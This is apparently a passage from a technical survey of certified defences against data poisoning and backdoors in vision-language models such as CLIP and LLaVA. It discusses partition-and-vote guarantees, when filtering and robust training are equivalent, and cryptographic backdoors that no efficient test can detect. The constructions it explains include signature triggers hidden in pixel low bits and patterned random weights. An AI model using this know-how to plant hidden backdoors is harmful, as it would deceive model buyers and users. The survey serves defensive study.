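If an answer wins by 700 votes to 200, adding or deleting up to 249 training examples cannot change it. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to a deletion and an addition that may fall in different parts of the training set.

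The guarantee doesn't depend on what the poison looks like, so it also covers clean-label poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it covers backdoors too, provided the trigger wouldn't fool the classifiers if they were trained without poison.

Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test pictures against more than 500 added training examples on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs. The guarantee is stronger on MNIST because digits are easier to learn from little data, so the training set can be split into many more parts.

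This is a serious obstacle for VLMs, which need a lot of data. To withstand 300 poisoned pairs, the number that produced a backdoor in Carlini and Terzis's experiments, a developer would need at least 601 models that all agreed. Dividing CLIP's 400 million pairs among 601 models would leave each with about 670,000, less than a third of what Huang and colleagues used for their already inaccurate models. Training on separate parts need not take much more computation than training one model on everything, but every request would have to go through all 601 models. A generative VLM's answers would also need to be grouped.

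A developer could split only the instruction-tuning data and start every model from the same pretrained weights. Splitting LLaVA's 158,000 samples into 101 parts would give each model about 1,560, and a unanimous answer would be safe against up to 50 poisoned samples. But poisoned samples in the shared pretraining data could affect all 101 votes.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models, chosen according to a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction needs $n$ clean examples and the training set has $N$, no method can withstand more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned ones. If this is true, splitting and voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each model is trained in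 the most data-efficient way.

### When filtering and robust training are the same problem

Manoj and Blum (2021) asked in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* when a backdoor is possible. In their setup, the attacker adds examples with a trigger and a false label to the training data but doesn't control the training. The learner chooses a model that fits the training data as well as possible.

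"Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning" shows that vulnerability to backdoors depends on memorisation capacity, the number of sets of irrelevant inputs that a model can label arbitrarily while still classifying ordinary data correctly. Suppose a spam filter has a weight for a symbol that never appears in ordinary emails. Changing that weight doesn't affect how the filter classifies those emails, so an attacker can use the symbol as a trigger. If the model has no such spare capacity for any trigger available to the attacker, a backdoor can't meet the paper's definition of success.

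The number of poisoned examples the proof requires doesn't grow with the amount of clean data. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. But the learner in the proof fits every training example perfectly, which a CLIP-type model doesn't do with millions of noisy captions, so adding clean data could still weaken a real attack.

Manoj and Blum also proved that removing enough of the poison and training a model that resists backdoors are nearly equivalent problems. In one direction, a developer who can filter the data can then apply adversarial training to the rest. In the other, a robust model can identify suspicious examples, because it will disagree with their false labels. The result requires several assumptions:

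- There are two classes, and some model in the learner's chosen family labels every clean example correctly.
- The learner knows which changes the attacker might use as triggers, and none of them alters the true label.
- The robust training problem has limited complexity (formally, a finite VC dimension), and there is enough clean data.
- Poison makes up at most a third of the data when going from filtering to robust training, and at most a sixth in the other direction.

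The equivalence concerns how much data each task needs. It extends to computing time only if the learner can carry out the adversarial training efficiently. Huang and colleagues cite the result for CLIP and call its assumptions mild, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover their setting, because their defender doesn't know the trigger and no model fits every web caption. It also doesn't cover clean-label poison, because it assumes the attacker always uses false labels.

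### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker who trains a model for someone else can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient in this sense if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

One way to backdoor a model works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest and, if it is, changes the output. In a picture, the signature could be hidden in the lowest bit of some pixel values. If one-way functions exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography, a tester without the key can't find any input on which the backdoored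 model differs from the original. Someone who inspects the weights might still notice the added component.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a second construction withstands inspection of the weights and training data, but only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer. In the main example, the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker uses the correct data and training method but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. Anyone who obtains one picture with the trigger and its original can work out the key, a weakness the signature backdoor doesn't have.

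Goldwasser and colleagues' result is consistent with Manoj and Blum's because the settings differ. Manoj and Blum's learner trains the model and looks for false examples in the training data. In Goldwasser and colleagues' setting, all the data may be genuine, so filtering would find nothing. Manoj and Blum also don't claim that filtering is easy, only that it is about as hard as robust training.

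Manoj and Blum's results and the guarantee from splitting the data are the relevant ones for an attacker who only posts pictures and captions online. Such an attacker can't insert a signature check or choose the random weights, so Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions are a closer match for someone who publishes a tampered model, as in BadVision. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that poisoned data would probably fail their standard of undetectability, because existing detectors can find statistical traces of it.

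A buyer could ask for proof that the trainer ran the agreed program on the agreed data, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used. Further training may not help either, since Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any neural network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

Smoothing can neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, because its guarantee holds even for a maliciously trained classifier. For example, random noise would destroy a signature stored in the lowest bits. But the trigger must be small compared with the noise, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor with a larger trigger.
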